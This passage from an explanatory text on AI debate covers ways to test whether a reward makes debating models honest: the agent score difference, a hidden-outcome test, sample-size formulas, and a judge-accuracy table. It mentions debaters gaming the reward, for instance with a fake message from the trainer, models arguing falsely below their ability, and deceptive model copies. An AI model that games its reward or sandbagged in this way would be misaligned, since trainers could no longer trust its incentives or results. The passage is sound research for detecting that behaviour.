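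agent score difference = log(judge's belief in the true answer when the model argues for it) − log(judge's belief in the false answer when the model argues for it)

If the judge assigns a probability of 0.8 to the true answer in one run and 0.6 to the false answer in the other, the difference is log 0.8 − log 0.6, or about 0.29 with natural logarithms. The probabilities don't have to add up to 1 because they come from separate runs. A positive difference means the model gets more reward for telling the truth.

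A judge can be accurate even when the scheme gives the model no incentive to be honest. Sudhir and colleagues describe a scheme in which the model picks whichever answer it likes and the judge always believes it. When they let Claude 3.5 Sonnet choose which answer to defend on school mathematics problems, it chose the correct one more than 90 per cent of the time, so the judge would be very accurate. But the judge would believe a false answer just as readily, so the agent score difference would be log 1 − log 1 = 0. The accuracy would come entirely from the model's existing honesty, which the scheme does nothing to maintain.

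Sudhir and colleagues ran a small experiment with 100 mathematics problems and GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Debate had the largest agent score difference of the methods they tested. A single adviser who could converse with the judge did worse than scoring the model against the judge's unaided opinion. All the models are now old, and Sudhir and colleagues warn that methods that do well on such tests may work only where correct answers are available.

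The same comparison can test a substitute reward. The trainer subtracts the average reward when debaters argue for false answers from the average when they argue for true ones. If debaters can move both judges to 80 per cent belief in either answer, the two-judge reward has a loss of 0.72 in both cases, so the difference is zero and the reward fails the test before any training begins.

A reward can be unsafe even if true arguments earn more reward than false ones on average. Suppose ordinary true arguments earn 0.5 and ordinary false ones 0.3, but a rare trick, such as a fake message from the trainer, earns 0.7. The difference between true and false arguments will look good until the model learns the trick in training. The measure also relies on models following an instruction to argue falsely. If a model argues falsely less well than it could, the reward looks better than it is.

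### Hiding the outcomes

To find out what training does, a trainer can use questions that have already resolved and pretend that they haven't:

1. Collect resolved questions whose outcomes the debaters and judges don't know.
2. Lock the outcomes away and set some of the questions aside for testing.
3. Train the debaters on the substitute reward alone.
4. At regular intervals, run debates on the test questions and record both the substitute reward and the judges' probabilities.
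5. When training is finished, unlock the outcomes and calculate the judges' Brier scores at each interval.

If the substitute reward rises and the Brier score falls, the judges are becoming more accurate, and the substitute has worked on these questions. If both rise, the debaters have learned to game the reward. If the reward doesn't rise, these debaters haven't learned to earn it, and the test doesn't show what stronger debaters would do. The trainer can also train another set of debaters on the real outcomes to see how much improvement was possible.

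Nobody should use the hidden outcomes to decide when to stop training or which settings to keep, because a contested proposition would have no known outcome to use. Training should also continue well past the point where the reward levels off. In the self-training experiment, stopping early would have shown the improvement but not the later collapse.

Qiu and colleagues compared honest and deceptive copies of one 7-billion-parameter model. When the expert had half a billion parameters, the honest copy earned the higher peer-prediction score on 80 per cent of questions. Replacing that expert with a 3-billion-parameter one from the same family reduced the share to 44 per cent. Because a small change can reverse the incentive, a trainer has to test the exact combination of debaters, judges and experts that will be used.

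The test needs many questions. To compare the judges before and after training, the trainer calculates the change in Brier score on each question. For an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real average change, with a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm, the number of questions is

n = [(1.96 + 0.84) × standard deviation ÷ change]²

If the changes have a standard deviation of 0.2 and the trainer wants to detect an average change of 0.02, the test needs (2.8 × 0.2 ÷ 0.02)² = 784 questions. Detecting a change of 0.01 takes 3,136. With 200 questions, the trainer could reliably detect only changes of about 0.04 or more, so a finding of "no significant harm" would not rule out quite serious harm.

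The formula assumes that the questions are independent. If they come in groups of ten about the same event, and the changes within a group have a correlation of 0.2, the trainer needs 2.8 times as many questions, or about 2,200. Repeating the training also matters, because even thousands of questions test only one trained set of debaters, and debaters from another run might learn a different trick.

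The average can also hide harm on questions where the judges' shared first opinion turned out to be wrong, which is where rewarding agreement does the most damage. The trainer should report results for these questions separately. Each group reported separately needs its own 784 questions for the same precision.

### Choosing the judges for the test

Carro and colleagues' comparison of 507 people and several language models shows that results with one kind of judge may not apply to another. The table gives accuracy before and after a debate for judges who were not instructed to hold a particular belief.

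| Judges | Before | After | Could the change be chance? |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, judging alone | 41.3% | 57.6% | Unlikely |
| People, votes weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% | Unlikely |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% | Unlikely |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% | Yes |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% | Yes |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 79.0% | Yes |
| Gemma 3, 4 billion parameters | 72.3% | 47.5% | Unlikely |

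Most of the models already knew many of the answers, so a debate could add little and could still mislead them. People knew fewer of the answers and gained more from the debates. Those who were more confident after a debate were also more often right. In a sample that combined people who judged the debated claim alone with people who also discussed it in groups, 61.3 per cent were right overall, compared with 74.0 per cent of those who were at least 75 per cent confident. Discussion after the debate did not improve the accuracy of human groups, which was 63.0 per cent before the discussion and 62.2 per cent after.

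A trainer who plans to show debates to people should therefore run at least part of the hidden-outcome test with people. Using a small model like Gemma as the judge could make a good reward look harmful, and using a model that already knows the answers could make a bad reward look safe. The debaters in these debates had no special training, so the results don't show how either kind of judge would cope with debaters trained for months to exploit it.

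### Claims with no outcome to hide

The hidden-outcome test can't include moral claims because they have no outcome to hide. Old moral disputes on which nearly everyone now agrees are a poor substitute, because the models already know the modern answer and today's agreement is another report, not an outcome.

Conceptual claims allow a partial test. A trainer could write a fictional legal code that settles whether certain acts count as "harm", give each debater some of its clauses, and ask judges who have seen none of it to decide new cases. The trainer could then check the judges' decisions against the full code and see whether a substitute reward leads debaters to explain the rules or to twist them. The test is partial because real conceptual disputes have no such code, and the debaters are often arguing about which rules to adopt.
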